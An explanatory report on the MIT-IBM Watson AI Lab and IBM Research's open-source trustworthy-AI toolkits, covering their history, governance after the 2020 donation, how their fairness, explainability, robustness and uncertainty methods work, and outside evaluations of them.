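# The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and IBM Research's trustworthy-AI toolkits and ethics principles

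## What is the MIT-IBM lab, and who made and owns the toolkits?

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab is a research partnership between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the computer company IBM. It began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2017 with funding from IBM, and has been called the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab since April 2026. Over the same years IBM Research, the company's worldwide research division, released four free software packages for testing and improving machine-learning models: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) and Uncertainty Quantification 360 (UQ360). IBM calls this kind of work trustworthy AI. The toolkits were IBM Research's own work rather than the lab's, although IBM Research also supplies the lab's IBM staff. In 2020 IBM gave three of the toolkits to a foundation.

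### The lab

IBM and MIT announced the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab on September 7, 2017. IBM planned to invest $240 million over ten years to support scientists from both institutions, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' copy of the university's news release. More than 100 researchers, professors and students were to work at IBM's research building in Cambridge and on the neighboring MIT campus. "Watson" was the brand of IBM's AI platform. The lab's co-chairs were Dario Gil, then a vice president at IBM Research, and Anantha Chandrakasan, then MIT's dean of engineering.

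The lab was organized around joint projects, which IBM and MIT invited MIT researchers and IBM scientists to propose in four areas. The first, "AI algorithms", covered systems that could handle more than one specialized task and learn from small amounts of data. The second, "physics of AI", covered new hardware and the overlap between machine learning and quantum computing. The third, applications to industry, emphasized health care and cybersecurity because IBM had the headquarters of both businesses nearby. The fourth, "advancing shared prosperity through AI", was economic research on how the benefits of AI might reach more people, countries and companies.

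In the founding plan, the partners said they wanted to study the ethical implications of AI for society, but none of the lab's four pillars was about the fairness or explainability of models. They expected the lab's scientists to publish, help release open-source material and encourage the ethical use of AI. They also wanted MIT faculty and students to start companies around the lab's inventions.

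In April 2026, MIT and IBM jointly announced that the lab had funded over 210 research projects, involving more than 150 MIT faculty members and 200 IBM researchers. They said the projects had produced over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles and the lab had funded more than 500 students and postdocs. They did not break these totals down by subject, so the totals don't show how much of the work concerned trustworthy AI.

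The same announcement, which the lab dates to April 29, 2026, introduced its new name, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. The lab replaced its four pillars with three areas: AI, algorithms and quantum computing. Each area has one leader from MIT and one from IBM. Jacob Andreas of MIT and Kenney Ng of IBM lead AI, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Vasileios Kalantzis lead algorithms, and Aram Harrow and Hanhee Paik lead quantum. Aude Oliva of MIT and David Cox of IBM remain the lab's directors. Chandrakasan, now MIT's provost, spoke of another ten years of work together, but the partners announced no new funding figure.

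Quantum computing has thus grown from part of one pillar into a third of the program, while nothing has replaced "shared prosperity". MIT and IBM mentioned trust in AI only once, when they said the AI area is to include systems for businesses to use in settings "where reliability, transparency, and trust are essential". (Oliva's phrase "trusted collaboration" referred to the partnership.) They did not mention fairness or the four toolkits.

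### Trustworthy AI and the teams behind the toolkits

IBM uses "trustworthy AI" to mean work on making models that are fair, explainable and robust, and that report how likely they are to be wrong. A fair model does not systematically favor one group of people over another, and an explainable one comes with some account of why it gave its answer. A robust model resists deliberate tampering, such as slight changes made to an image so that the model gets it wrong.

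IBM's terminology changed as it developed the software. In 2018 IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* described robustness as "a key component of trusted AI", and in 2019 Computerworld still referred to IBM's "Trusted AI project". By 2021 the term was "trustworthy AI", and IBM's researchers aimed to connect uncertainty with its other "pillars", such as fairness and transparency. Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, who announced the 2020 donation for IBM, called technology "only one part of the equation" and wanted developers to also consider who uses an AI system, how they use it, and how it affects people.

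A software toolkit is a collection of ready-made code that programmers install and call from their own programs, so they don't have to rebuild a method from a research paper. All four of IBM's toolkits are in Python, the usual language of machine learning, and come with tutorials and worked examples. They are also open source, which means the license lets anyone use, change and pass on the code. ART uses the MIT License, a standard text that thousands of unrelated projects use and that doesn't imply MIT was involved in the work.

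Nicolae and Sinn (2018) introduced ART, the first of the toolkits, on April 17, 2018, in *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. Computerworld credits the release to IBM Research Ireland, and the addresses on the technical paper by Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, support this. Six of the twelve authors worked in Ireland, three at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California and two at its headquarters laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. The twelfth, Valentina Zantedeschi, belonged to a French university and contributed as an intern at the Irish laboratory. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave IBM Research scientists a grant for work on adversarial attacks.

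AIF360 followed in September 2018. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* presented it as a companion to ART that the team had built "as a summer project". *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) lists eighteen authors, twelve at Yorktown Heights, five in Bangalore and one in New Delhi. They wanted a common package in which academics could compare their methods and companies could adopt them. IBM also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it had built its methods for detecting and reducing bias into its product Watson OpenScale.

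The explainability toolkit, AIX360, dates from August 8, 2019. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) lists all twenty of its authors under the single heading "IBM Research". UQ360 followed in June 2021. *Uncertainty Quantification 360* (Ghosh, Liao and colleagues, 2021) has seven authors, all with IBM e-mail addresses. Five of them had already worked on the fairness or explainability toolkit.

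Across 57 author entries, the four papers list only one affiliation outside IBM, a French one. No author listed the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. This is good evidence that the toolkits were IBM's products. It is weaker evidence about the people who made them, because someone with an IBM address could also have worked on a lab project, and a method in a toolkit could have come from one.

### The donation of 2020

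LF AI, since renamed LF AI & Data, received three of the toolkits. It is the part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit consortium, that looks after open-source AI projects. IBM and LF AI had set up a Trusted AI Committee at the foundation in 2019, and it had grown to more than ten organizations by the time of the donation.

The transfer took about three months. On June 18, 2020, LF AI's technical council voted to accept ART, AIF360 and AIX360 as "incubation" projects, the stage for projects that have yet to prove a broad base of contributors. Under LF AI's rules (2019), the council could approve this on its own, and the governing board had to approve only a later promotion. IBM made the donation public on June 29, the date of SiliconANGLE's *IBM donates machine learning tooling to enable 'responsible' AI* (2020), while the two sides were still drawing up the projects' charters and moving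 their accounts. On September 22, LF AI (2020) announced that the three projects had formally moved in. The legal work was complete, and the projects had new logos, websites and locations on GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code.

When IBM donated the toolkits to the Linux Foundation, it handed control of their development to a body that belongs to no single vendor. Little changed for programmers who only wanted to run the code, which was already free to use. But according to TechTarget's *IBM donates AI ethics tools to Linux Foundation*, a company that owns an open-source project can limit who works on it, its direction and how fast it changes. Animesh Singh, the IBM architect who proposed the transfer with two colleagues, stressed that users would have "no IP or trademark concerns". LF AI & Data asks that its projects allow neutral ownership of assets such as the trademark,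 web domain or GitHub account. Anyone must be able to join the technical community, whether or not they pay the foundation. The code therefore moved from IBM's GitHub account to one named Trusted-AI.

The people in charge changed much less. LF AI & Data's *Proposing projects*, the foundation's table of hosted projects, lists Singh as the technical lead of all three toolkits. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, written after the donation, describes IBM's own team as leading ART's development. Neutral governance allows outsiders to take over the work if they want to, and the three projects have differed considerably in attracting outsiders who do.

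### The projects in 2026

ART is the only one that has "graduated", or reached the foundation's highest stage. The project table dates this to February 15, 2022, but LF AI & Data's announcement gives figures for the project "as of their graduation in December 2021". Graduation requires more than one vote, which may explain the two dates.

To graduate at LF AI & Data, a project must have substantial code contributions from at least five organizations, at least 1,000 stars on GitHub (a star is roughly a user's bookmark) and a gold badge for good development practice. It also needs a year of steady contributions and at least one collaboration with another of the foundation's projects. The governing board and two-thirds of the technical council must then approve it. A graduated project gets a voting seat on the council and may apply for funding. When ART graduated, it had more than 2,800 stars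 and 343 contributors. Singh said the organizations that contributed to it or used it included Microsoft, Intel, General Motors and several universities.

The project has been in respectable shape since then, though development is slow. In October 2026 the Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* dashboard counted contributors from 126 organizations over the project's life, but only three active maintainers, the people who can merge changes into the code. They took a median of 30 days to respond. The foundation gave the project a health score of 43 out of 65, or "Fair", with slow development lowering the score. The dashboard also classed ART as "Active", partly for "regular releases", although the latest version shown on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page in June 2026 was 1.20.1, from July 7, 2025. People still use the package, which had 27,716 downloads in the preceding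 30 days, though that count includes downloads by automated test systems. In May 2026 the official US vulnerability database published an entry, NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), for a flaw in versions up to 1.20.1. One component loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code.

AIF360 and AIX360 were still in incubation when LF AI & Data stopped maintaining its project table in October 2024, nearly three years after the 18-month milestone it had set for each. In April 2026 ecosyste.ms, an index of software packages, counted 2,679 stars for AIF360, well over the number that graduation requires, and 74 people who had committed code, so low popularity is unlikely to be the obstacle. A lack of steady work seems likelier. The release history in piwheels' *aif360* shows that the larger updates between January 2019 and February 2024 came out nine to eighteen months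 apart. Version 0.6.1 followed on April 8, 2024, and was still the newest two years later.

AIX360's age causes a more awkward problem, because its methods don't all run on the same version of Python. PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* still listed version 0.3.0 as current in May 2026. That version added many methods to the original eight, but several of the older ones, including contrastive explanations, run only on Python 3.6, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2021. Most of the others need Python 3.10. A user who wants to compare methods from the two groups has to keep two separate installations.

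UQ360 came out a year after the council's vote, so it was not part of the donation. The foundation's project table does not list it at any later date, and IBM's *UQ360* repository was still under the company's GitHub account in May 2026. It has had the least attention of the four toolkits. Safety CLI's *Uq360* lists only two versions of the package, the second from October 4, 2021. IBM's instructions for installing the toolkit from source specify Python 3.7 and direct users to a GitHub server on IBM's domain rather than the public site.

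## What do the four toolkits compute, and how well do their methods perform?

AIF360 measures how differently a model treats groups of people and offers ways to reduce the difference. AIX360 produces explanations, ART tests models against attacks, and UQ360 estimates how wrong a prediction might be. IBM built all four mainly for models that sort cases into classes, such as "approve" and "deny", or predict a number. Outsiders have tested AIF360's methods extensively, with mixed results. Most of the evidence for AIX360 consists of successes reported by IBM's own researchers, and there is even less evidence for ART and UQ360.

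### AIF360

A programmer using AIF360 first chooses a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex that divides people into groups. They also specify which group has historically had the advantage (the "privileged" group) and which outcome is favorable, such as getting a loan. The two simplest fairness metrics compare how often each group gets that outcome. Statistical parity difference is the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's, so 0 means equal rates and a negative number means the privileged group does better. Disparate impact is the unprivileged group's rate divided by the privileged group's, so 1 means equal rates.

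Suppose a bank approved 36 of 60 privileged loan applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 unprivileged ones (30%). The statistical parity difference is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, and the disparate impact is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. A model trained on these decisions will probably reproduce the gap. Deleting the protected attribute doesn't solve this, because other columns often carry the same information. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which removing the attribute left models about as unfair as before.

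The first release of AIF360 had nine algorithms for reducing such gaps. Pre-processing algorithms change the training data, in-processing algorithms change how the model learns, and post-processing algorithms change the model's decisions without changing the model. Adversarial debiasing, an in-processing method, trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and trains the first model to make that difficult. Reject option classification, a post-processing method, gives the favorable outcome to unprivileged applicants and the unfavorable one to privileged applicants in the cases where the model is least certain. The choice of method depends partly on access to the model. A bank that bought its model from a supplier and can't retrain it can use only post-processing.

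Reweighing is a pre-processing method, and simple enough to work through by hand. It gives each record in the training data a weight, which determines how much that record counts when the model learns:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The label is the outcome in the record, here "approved" or "denied". The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has both. In the bank's records, 60% of applicants are privileged, 48% got a loan, and 36% fall into both categories. The weight for privileged applicants with a loan is therefore 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.8.

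| Group and label | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, approved | 36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Privileged, denied | 24 | 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Unprivileged, approved | 12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Unprivileged, denied | 28 | 0.743 | 20.8 |

The weighted approval rate is now 28.8 / 60 = 48% for the privileged group and 19.2 / 40 = 48% for the unprivileged group. During training, a mistake about an approved unprivileged applicant counts twice as much as a mistake about an approved privileged one. The labels don't change. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, points out that reweighing is useful only if the model can take the weights into account.

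The method also works as calculated on real data. Bellamy and colleagues applied it to US census records, in which women less often have an income above $50,000. In records held out from training, the statistical parity difference went from −0.2021 to −0.0119. The method equalizes the data, but a model trained on that data may still make unequal decisions, because it can use occupation, working hours and other columns that can still differ between the groups.

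Bellamy and colleagues therefore also compared models with and without each of the nine algorithms. They used the census data (45,222 records), German credit records (1,000) and COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended (6,167). They randomly split each dataset 25 times into training, tuning and testing sets and averaged the results. Reweighing and optimized pre-processing, which edits the records themselves, made the models fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification greatly improved fairness but significantly reduced accuracy, and the researchers called it "brittle". Two other post-processing methods had little effect on fairness or accuracy. Results varied much more between splits on the small German dataset, so a company with a thousand records can't rely on a single run.

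Chen and colleagues, at University College London and King's College London, later ran a much larger test, with less encouraging results. They tried 17 methods, 15 of them from AIF360 (some were variants of the same algorithm), on eight tasks with seven types of model, and repeated each combination 50 times. Fairness improved significantly in only 46% of the scenarios. The models' performance fell significantly in 53%, and in 25% both fairness and performance got worse. Even the most successful method beat the others in just 30% of scenarios.

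These figures pool good methods with bad ones, so they don't refute IBM's finding about reweighing. But they do make it risky to pick an algorithm from the toolkit and assume it will help. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods with a crude baseline that shrinks the gap between groups by replacing a random share of a model's predictions with the most common answer. This makes the model equally bad for everyone, so a method that reduces accuracy should at least do better than the baseline.

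Results also depend on the metric, and AIF360 has 71 of them because no single one suits every case. Suppose 60% of the bank's privileged applicants and 30% of its unprivileged applicants would repay a loan, and a model predicts perfectly who they are. The model is fair by equal opportunity difference, since everyone in either group who would repay gets a loan, but its statistical parity difference is −0.30. To get that to zero, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. Whether it should do so depends on why the repayment rates differ, including whether past discrimination is part of the reason, and the software can't determine that.

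The public dispute over COMPAS between the news organization ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind the software that scored the defendants, centered on the two sides' use of different fairness metrics. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) notes that some popular metrics cannot be satisfied together in real conditions, even approximately. Bellamy and colleagues accept this, and say that users must choose a metric with knowledge of the subject and of their own "worldview".

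### AIX360

A rejected loan applicant and the manager who oversees the bank's lending model need different explanations. Arya and colleagues therefore arranged AIX360's methods in a decision tree of questions about what the user wants to know. Does the user want to understand the data or a model? If it's a model, do they want an explanation of one decision ("local") or of the model's overall behavior ("global")? And is the model interpretable by design, like a short list of rules, or does it need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training?

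They illustrate this with a bank. A loan officer who wants to check the model's recommendation to approve Alice's loan needs a local, post-hoc explanation, which a method called ProtoDash can provide by finding similar past applicants. The toolkit has contrastive explanations for Bob, whose application failed and who wants to know what he could change. For an executive who wants a global explanation, ProfWeight can use a complex model to improve a simpler one that people can read. The toolkit had no methods for some branches of the tree, and it offered no interactive explanations that a user could question further.

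*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) reports how the methods did in practice. Its best-documented case is a 2018 contest held by FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score. Contestants had to predict whether applicants for home-equity credit lines would repay, and explain their predictions. IBM's team used a method that searches for short rules, and produced a model with two rules of three conditions each. The model was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind.

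The entry won first place in FICO's empirical evaluation. Data scientists saw each model's explanations but not its predictions, and had to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. This is a reasonable test of whether people understand a model, though it favors very short models. FICO did not disclose the scores, so the margin of victory is unknown. The contest took place before AIX360 existed, so the result is evidence for the method rather than the software.

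In the other notable case, a semiconductor manufacturer wanted to predict the quality of chips during etching, and its engineers wanted a decision tree because they were used to reading them. IBM's researchers used ProfWeight to transfer information from an accurate neural network to a small tree, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The tree identified certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning as factors in chip quality. The engineers began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. According to Arya and colleagues, a 1% gain can be worth billions of dollars in this industry.

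The toolkit's own authors wrote both accounts. The FICO result is stronger because outsiders did the judging. The factory account includes no comparison with similar equipment whose settings stayed the same, so other changes could have contributed to the better yield. Arya and colleagues also don't name the manufacturer, which makes the figure hard to check.

### ART

Programmers build models with many libraries, and a test written for one usually won't run on another. ART solves this with a wrapper, a layer of code that gives every model the same basic commands, such as those for training and making predictions. Nicolae and colleagues list nine supported libraries, covering neural networks and simpler models such as decision trees. Some tests need only the model's predictions, while others also need its gradients, which show how the output would change if the input changed slightly. The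 wrapper supplies gradients for models that have them.

A programmer can attach several defences to the same wrapper, and ART applies them in sequence. Some clean up inputs before they reach the model, while others add altered examples to the training data or try to detect suspicious inputs as they arrive. Because the commands stay the same, the programmer can run the same test with and without a defence and compare the results.

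The toolkit covers four threats. Evasion means altering an input, called an adversarial example once altered, so that the model gets it wrong. Poisoning means tampering with the training data. Extraction means copying a model by sending it many queries, and inference means using a model to learn private facts about the people in its training data. Version 1.4, which IBM Research released in 2020, was the first to cover all four.

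An inference attack can reveal private information just by showing that someone's record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, for example, this would reveal the person's diagnosis. IBM Research tested two protections on a model that predicts income: differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, and making the training records less specific. Both made the attack less successful, and IBM reported a minimal loss of accuracy. The test is an example of how to run such a comparison, but it covered only one model and one dataset, so other users can't assume they would get similar results.

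The ART paper by Nicolae and colleagues is closer to a manual. It gives the mathematics of each attack and defence, but ART has no equivalent of AIF360's comparison of nine algorithms. ART's robustness metrics typically measure how much an input has to change before the model gets it wrong. When this is measured by running a particular attack, the result is optimistic, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. A good result in ART therefore means only that the model withstood the tests its owner chose to run. The toolkit also includes CLEVER, a score that doesn't depend on one particular attack, and a way to verify the robustness of models made of decision trees.

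### UQ360

A model that predicts a house will sell for $400,000 is more useful if it also gives a range. UQ360 has two families of methods for producing ranges and other estimates of uncertainty. Intrinsic methods build the estimate into the model from the start, as in a neural network that learns a spread of plausible settings instead of a single best one. Extrinsic methods add the estimate to an existing model, for instance by training a "meta-model" to learn where the first model tends to go wrong. The toolkit's infinitesimal jackknife method estimates how the model would differ if the data had been slightly different, without retraining it each time.

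An uncertainty estimate can be wrong, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that developers shouldn't show users a poorly calibrated one. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 80% confidence to each of a thousand predictions, about 800 should be correct.

UQ360 measures the coverage of predicted intervals, which is the share of true values that fall inside them. If a model produces 100 intervals at the 95% level and only 88 contain the true value, the model is probably overconfident and its intervals too narrow, because a model with true 95% coverage would score 88 or lower less than 1% of the time.

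A model can achieve high coverage just by predicting very wide intervals. Predicting that every house will sell for between $1 and $1 billion gives perfect coverage but is useless. UQ360 therefore also measures the average width of the intervals, and the better model is the one with narrower intervals at the promised coverage. Oddly, a code example in Ghosh and colleagues' own paper chooses between settings by highest coverage alone, which would favor needlessly wide intervals.

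Ghosh and colleagues describe the methods but don't test them against each other. The most useful outside assessment is *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (Pintz, Sicking and colleagues, 2022), which screened 180 code repositories and compared the 11 that qualified. UQ360 had the widest range of methods and was one of two toolkits with the most comprehensive tools for evaluating estimates. Its main limitation was that where a method has to assume a shape for the errors, UQ360 supports only the Gaussian, or bell curve, which poorly fits quantities such as hospital bills, a few of which are enormous. The survey compared the toolkits' features but didn't test the accuracy of their estimates.

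### Language models and IBM's later toolkits

Large language models don't fit this design well, and the problem is clearest for fairness. A bank's lending model serves a known population and makes one kind of decision, so AIF360 can compare the outcomes of two groups. A general-purpose language model drafts e-mails, answers medical questions and writes code for people worldwide. Anthis and colleagues argue that there is no single population on which to measure such a model, and that different uses require different treatment of the same trait. For example, sex should not affect a credit decision but may be essential to a medical one.

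They don't prove this mathematically, and they recommend instead testing language models in specific settings, where the older metrics still work. For example, a bank that used a language model to approve loans could record the model's decisions and calculate the statistical parity difference as before.

Explanations run into a different difficulty, because the output is a passage of text rather than a label or number. IBM responded with a new toolkit, In-Context Explainability 360, which Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025), in *ICX360*, describe. It explains a response by the parts of the prompt that mattered most to it, and has three methods:

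- MExGen removes pieces of the prompt and measures how much the response changes. It starts with large pieces such as sentences and then breaks down some of them further, which saves time on long documents.
- CELL looks for small edits to the prompt that would have led to a different kind of response, such as one that contradicts the original.
- Token Highlighter uses the model's gradients to score each word or word fragment, so it needs access to the model's internals.

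In AIX360's terms, these are all local, post-hoc explanations. A doctor could use them to see which sentence in a patient's file an answer relied on. They don't show what happened inside the model between prompt and response. Wei and colleagues left out methods that try to show this. They cite an earlier comparison in which MExGen's approach performed better than a standard one in Captum, a rival toolkit, with the same number of queries to the model.

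IBM's other new toolkit is for changing a language model's behavior. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods into four types by what they change: the prompt, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal state while it runs, or the way it selects the words of its response. The toolkit lets developers combine these methods and measure their side effects.

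The side effects can be considerable. In one experiment, Miehling and colleagues gradually increased the strength of a method that makes a model pay more attention to the instructions in its prompt. Up to a point, the model followed instructions better, but the quality of its responses fell somewhat. Beyond that point, quality fell further and the model also got worse at following instructions. In a separate test on truthfulness, combining two methods gave a better balance between true and informative answers than either did alone. Both experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so the best settings may well differ for larger models.

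IBM Research's *Lightweight tools for ‘steering’ LLMs down the right path* groups these two toolkits with Risk Atlas Nexus. According to *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), Nexus is a collection of open-source tools that connects a catalog of AI risks to relevant tests and remedies. IBM also makes *Granite Guardian*, a set of models that check the prompts and responses of any language model for problems such as social bias, violence and made-up facts.

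None of the three toolkits covers security or uncertainty. ART has kept its original scope. Version 1.20.0 added support for newer object-detection models and another robustness score, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, but nothing for language models. The UQ360 metrics that Ghosh and colleagues describe are for classification and regression, not generated text. However, IBM's researchers are working on uncertainty in language models. IBM Research's *Trustworthy AI* page lists a 2026 conference paper on estimating it without access to a model's internals.

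## Which researchers and methods passed between the lab and the toolkits?

CLEVER, a robustness score in ART, is the clearest case of a toolkit method that the lab helped fund. Most of the other links are people who worked with both MIT and IBM. IBM researchers who built the toolkits also led projects with MIT professors, and a former MIT student whose PhD the lab funded now writes software for IBM. The evidence for these links varies in strength. If a paper acknowledges funding from the lab, the lab was certainly involved. A shared author or a double affiliation shows that people worked together or belonged to both organizations, but not who paid for a particular piece of work.

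### CLEVER

Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research developed CLEVER with Luca Daniel's group at MIT and researchers from two other institutions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges partial support from the lab for Daniel and the lead author, Tsui-Wei Weng of MIT. Another MIT program also supported them, and the US National Science Foundation supported two of their co-authors.

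Running an attack gives only an upper limit on the change needed to fool a model. CLEVER estimates a lower limit, a distance within which no attack should succeed. A classifier scores every class and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose a model scores "cat" 2 points above "dog" for an image, and this lead can shrink by at most 4 points for each unit of change in the image. An attacker then has to change the image by at least 2 / 4 = 0.5 units to get the answer "dog".

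CLEVER score = margin / estimated maximum slope

The slope is the rate at which the lead changes as the input changes. If the attacker will accept any wrong answer, the score is the lowest result across all the other classes.

The result would be a guarantee if the true maximum slope were known. But a standard test image consists of 150,528 numbers, so nobody can check every possible variation of it. Weng and colleagues therefore estimate the maximum with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They pick 1,024 random points near the image, record the steepest slope among them, and repeat this 500 times. They then fit a curve with a finite upper end to the 500 maxima and take that end as the maximum slope. If the estimate is 4 but the true maximum is 8, the safe distance is 0.25, not the estimated 0.5.

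Researchers can check this by running attacks, because a valid lower limit can never be larger than a change that fooled the model. Weng and colleagues compared the two on 100 images for each of three large image classifiers. For two of the classifiers, the score was too high on at most 4% of images. For the third, Inception-v3, it was too high on 15% to 25%, depending on which wrong answer the attack aimed for, though usually by a fairly small amount. The score is also practical to compute, since they found that 50 or 100 repetitions were usually enough. For Inception-v3, that took about 7 to 15 minutes per image and target class on a single graphics card of the time.

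Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, objected within months that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), he imagines a fragile model with an added step that rounds each input to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly affects the model's answers, but it turns the output into a staircase, flat except at the jumps. Random points almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER measures slopes of zero and rates the model as highly robust.

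CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow anticipated the objection that his staircase misused the method. He replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which the theory allows and random points still miss. He also pointed out that computers store numbers with limited precision, so every function they calculate is either constant or a staircase at a small enough scale. His most practical worry was that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails this way, so someone who gets a good score can't tell whether the model is robust or the random points missed its steep parts.

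Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in October 2018 with *On Extensions of CLEVER*, which again acknowledged the lab's partial support for Weng and Daniel. They say they designed the score for people who have full access to the model and know how it processes its inputs. Such a person can run the rounding step as usual but ignore it when calculating slopes, because the rounded image is nearly the same as the original. They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier, reducing each color channel from 8 bits to 3. For randomly chosen target classes, the average score was 0.356 without rounding and 0.262 with it. Compressing the images as JPEGs, which also hides slopes, gave 0.278. Neither step inflated the score, as they had wanted to show.

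Their conclusion that the objection could be "safely eliminated" goes too far. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if users knew about the hidden slopes and removed the cause. The reply shows how to do this for a rounding step the user knows about. It also explains that some accidental causes are less likely to matter because CLEVER uses the model's raw scores rather than its final probabilities, which can flatten out. But it offers no way to detect a cause that nobody has noticed, so it is safest to treat a high CLEVER score as one piece of evidence alongside the results of strong attacks.

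ART includes CLEVER among its metrics. The ART paper, by Nicolae and colleagues, shares no authors with the CLEVER paper, so the method reached the toolkit through publication rather than through a shared team. Two of ART's attacks, ZOO and the elastic-net attack EAD, also come from papers that Chen co-wrote, but without Daniel or Weng.

People outside IBM have used the CLEVER score through ART. *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (2022) describes tests on a model that recognizes individual devices by how their hardware behaves. Training the model on adversarial examples lowered its average CLEVER score against untargeted attacks from 0.0056 to 0.0045, but raised its result on ART's empirical robustness metric, which relies on a particular attack, from 0.0616 to 0.0648. The defence therefore appeared to make the model less robust by one metric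 and more robust by the other, although both changes were small.

### Contrastive explanations

AIX360 also drew on Chen's work on attacks. He and Amit Dhurandhar contributed equally to the contrastive explanations method, which explains a decision by what is present in the input and what is absent from it. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient who has a cough, a cold and a fever but no chills or sputum. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, and a doctor diagnoses flu because chills and sputum are absent. "Pertinent positives" are the features whose presence is enough for the decision, and "pertinent negatives" are those that must stay absent.

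The method finds a pertinent negative by searching for the smallest addition to the input that would change the model's decision. For a handwritten 3, this was a short horizontal line at the top that would have made the model classify it as a 5. The explanation is that the digit is a 3 partly because that line is absent.

An attacker searching for an adversarial example solves almost the same problem, since both want a small change that flips the answer. The method scores each candidate change on three things, and looks for the lowest total:

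- whether the model still gives its original answer, which counts against the change
- the size of the change, measured by an "elastic net" penalty that favors altering few features and altering them little
- how unrealistic the altered input looks to an autoencoder, a second neural network trained to reproduce normal examples

The elastic-net penalty gave the EAD attack its name. An attack can add and remove features at the same time, whereas a pertinent negative can only add them. For pertinent positives, the method reverses the goal and looks for the smallest part of the input that still produces the original answer. Dhurandhar and colleagues say their work shows how to adapt attack methods to produce explanations.

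Dhurandhar and colleagues used the check for realism on handwritten digits but not on brain scans, because they had too few scans to train an autoencoder. They also left it out for a company's invoices, where any combination of values was plausible. Without the check, the method could suggest changes that fool the model but make no sense to a person, which would make the explanation more like an ordinary attack.

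The IT division of a large corporation later used the contrastive method on a model that sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The model was right almost 95% of the time, but people distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Arya and colleagues, including Chen, report that experts found about 80% of the method's explanations for misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for the previous approach. That approach resembled LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simpler one near a single case. The corporation then built the contrastive method into its software for managing cloud services.

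This is a large improvement in how convincing the explanations were, but weaker evidence that they were correct, because an explanation can sound reasonable without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The experts also felt that most of the mistakes were acceptable once explained, so they may have come to trust the model more without it becoming more accurate. Arya and colleagues don't say how many complaints or experts were involved.

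The contrastive method looks like IBM's work rather than the lab's. Its authors list IBM Research and the University of Michigan, and Arya and colleagues list only IBM Research. Chen collaborated with MIT on CLEVER the same year, but that doesn't make the contrastive method a product of the lab.

### Uncertainty and individual fairness

Prasanna Sattigeri connects the two organizations more directly than Chen does. He co-wrote the papers on AIF360, AIX360 and UQ360, and his website, *Prasanna Sattigeri*, lists both IBM Research and the lab as his employer. He also worked on AIF360's code. In a copy of AIF360's records, ecosyste.ms credits him with 26 of 358 changes, under two e-mail addresses, and Samuel Hoffman, another IBM co-author, with 160.

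Sattigeri's *Curriculum Vitae* dates his current post from December 2015, almost two years before the lab opened, so he must have started at IBM Research and joined the lab later. He lists himself as principal investigator on two projects with MIT professors, one with Gregory Wornell on trustworthy learning with limited data and one with David Sontag on decisions that people and AI systems share. The project with Sontag fits a paper on when a model should leave a prediction to a human, which is among the lab publications on the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Prasanna Sattigeri* page.

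The project with Wornell overlaps with UQ360's subject, since predictions from a model trained on few examples are more uncertain, but the toolkit's methods don't appear to have come from that project. Ghosh and colleagues, who include Sattigeri, cite no paper by Wornell in their description of UQ360 and credit its meta-models to papers by Jiri Navratil and other researchers. When Sattigeri presented the three toolkits with his IBM colleagues Arya and Ramamurthy in 2021, his biography in their *Trusted AI Toolkits* mentioned only IBM Research.

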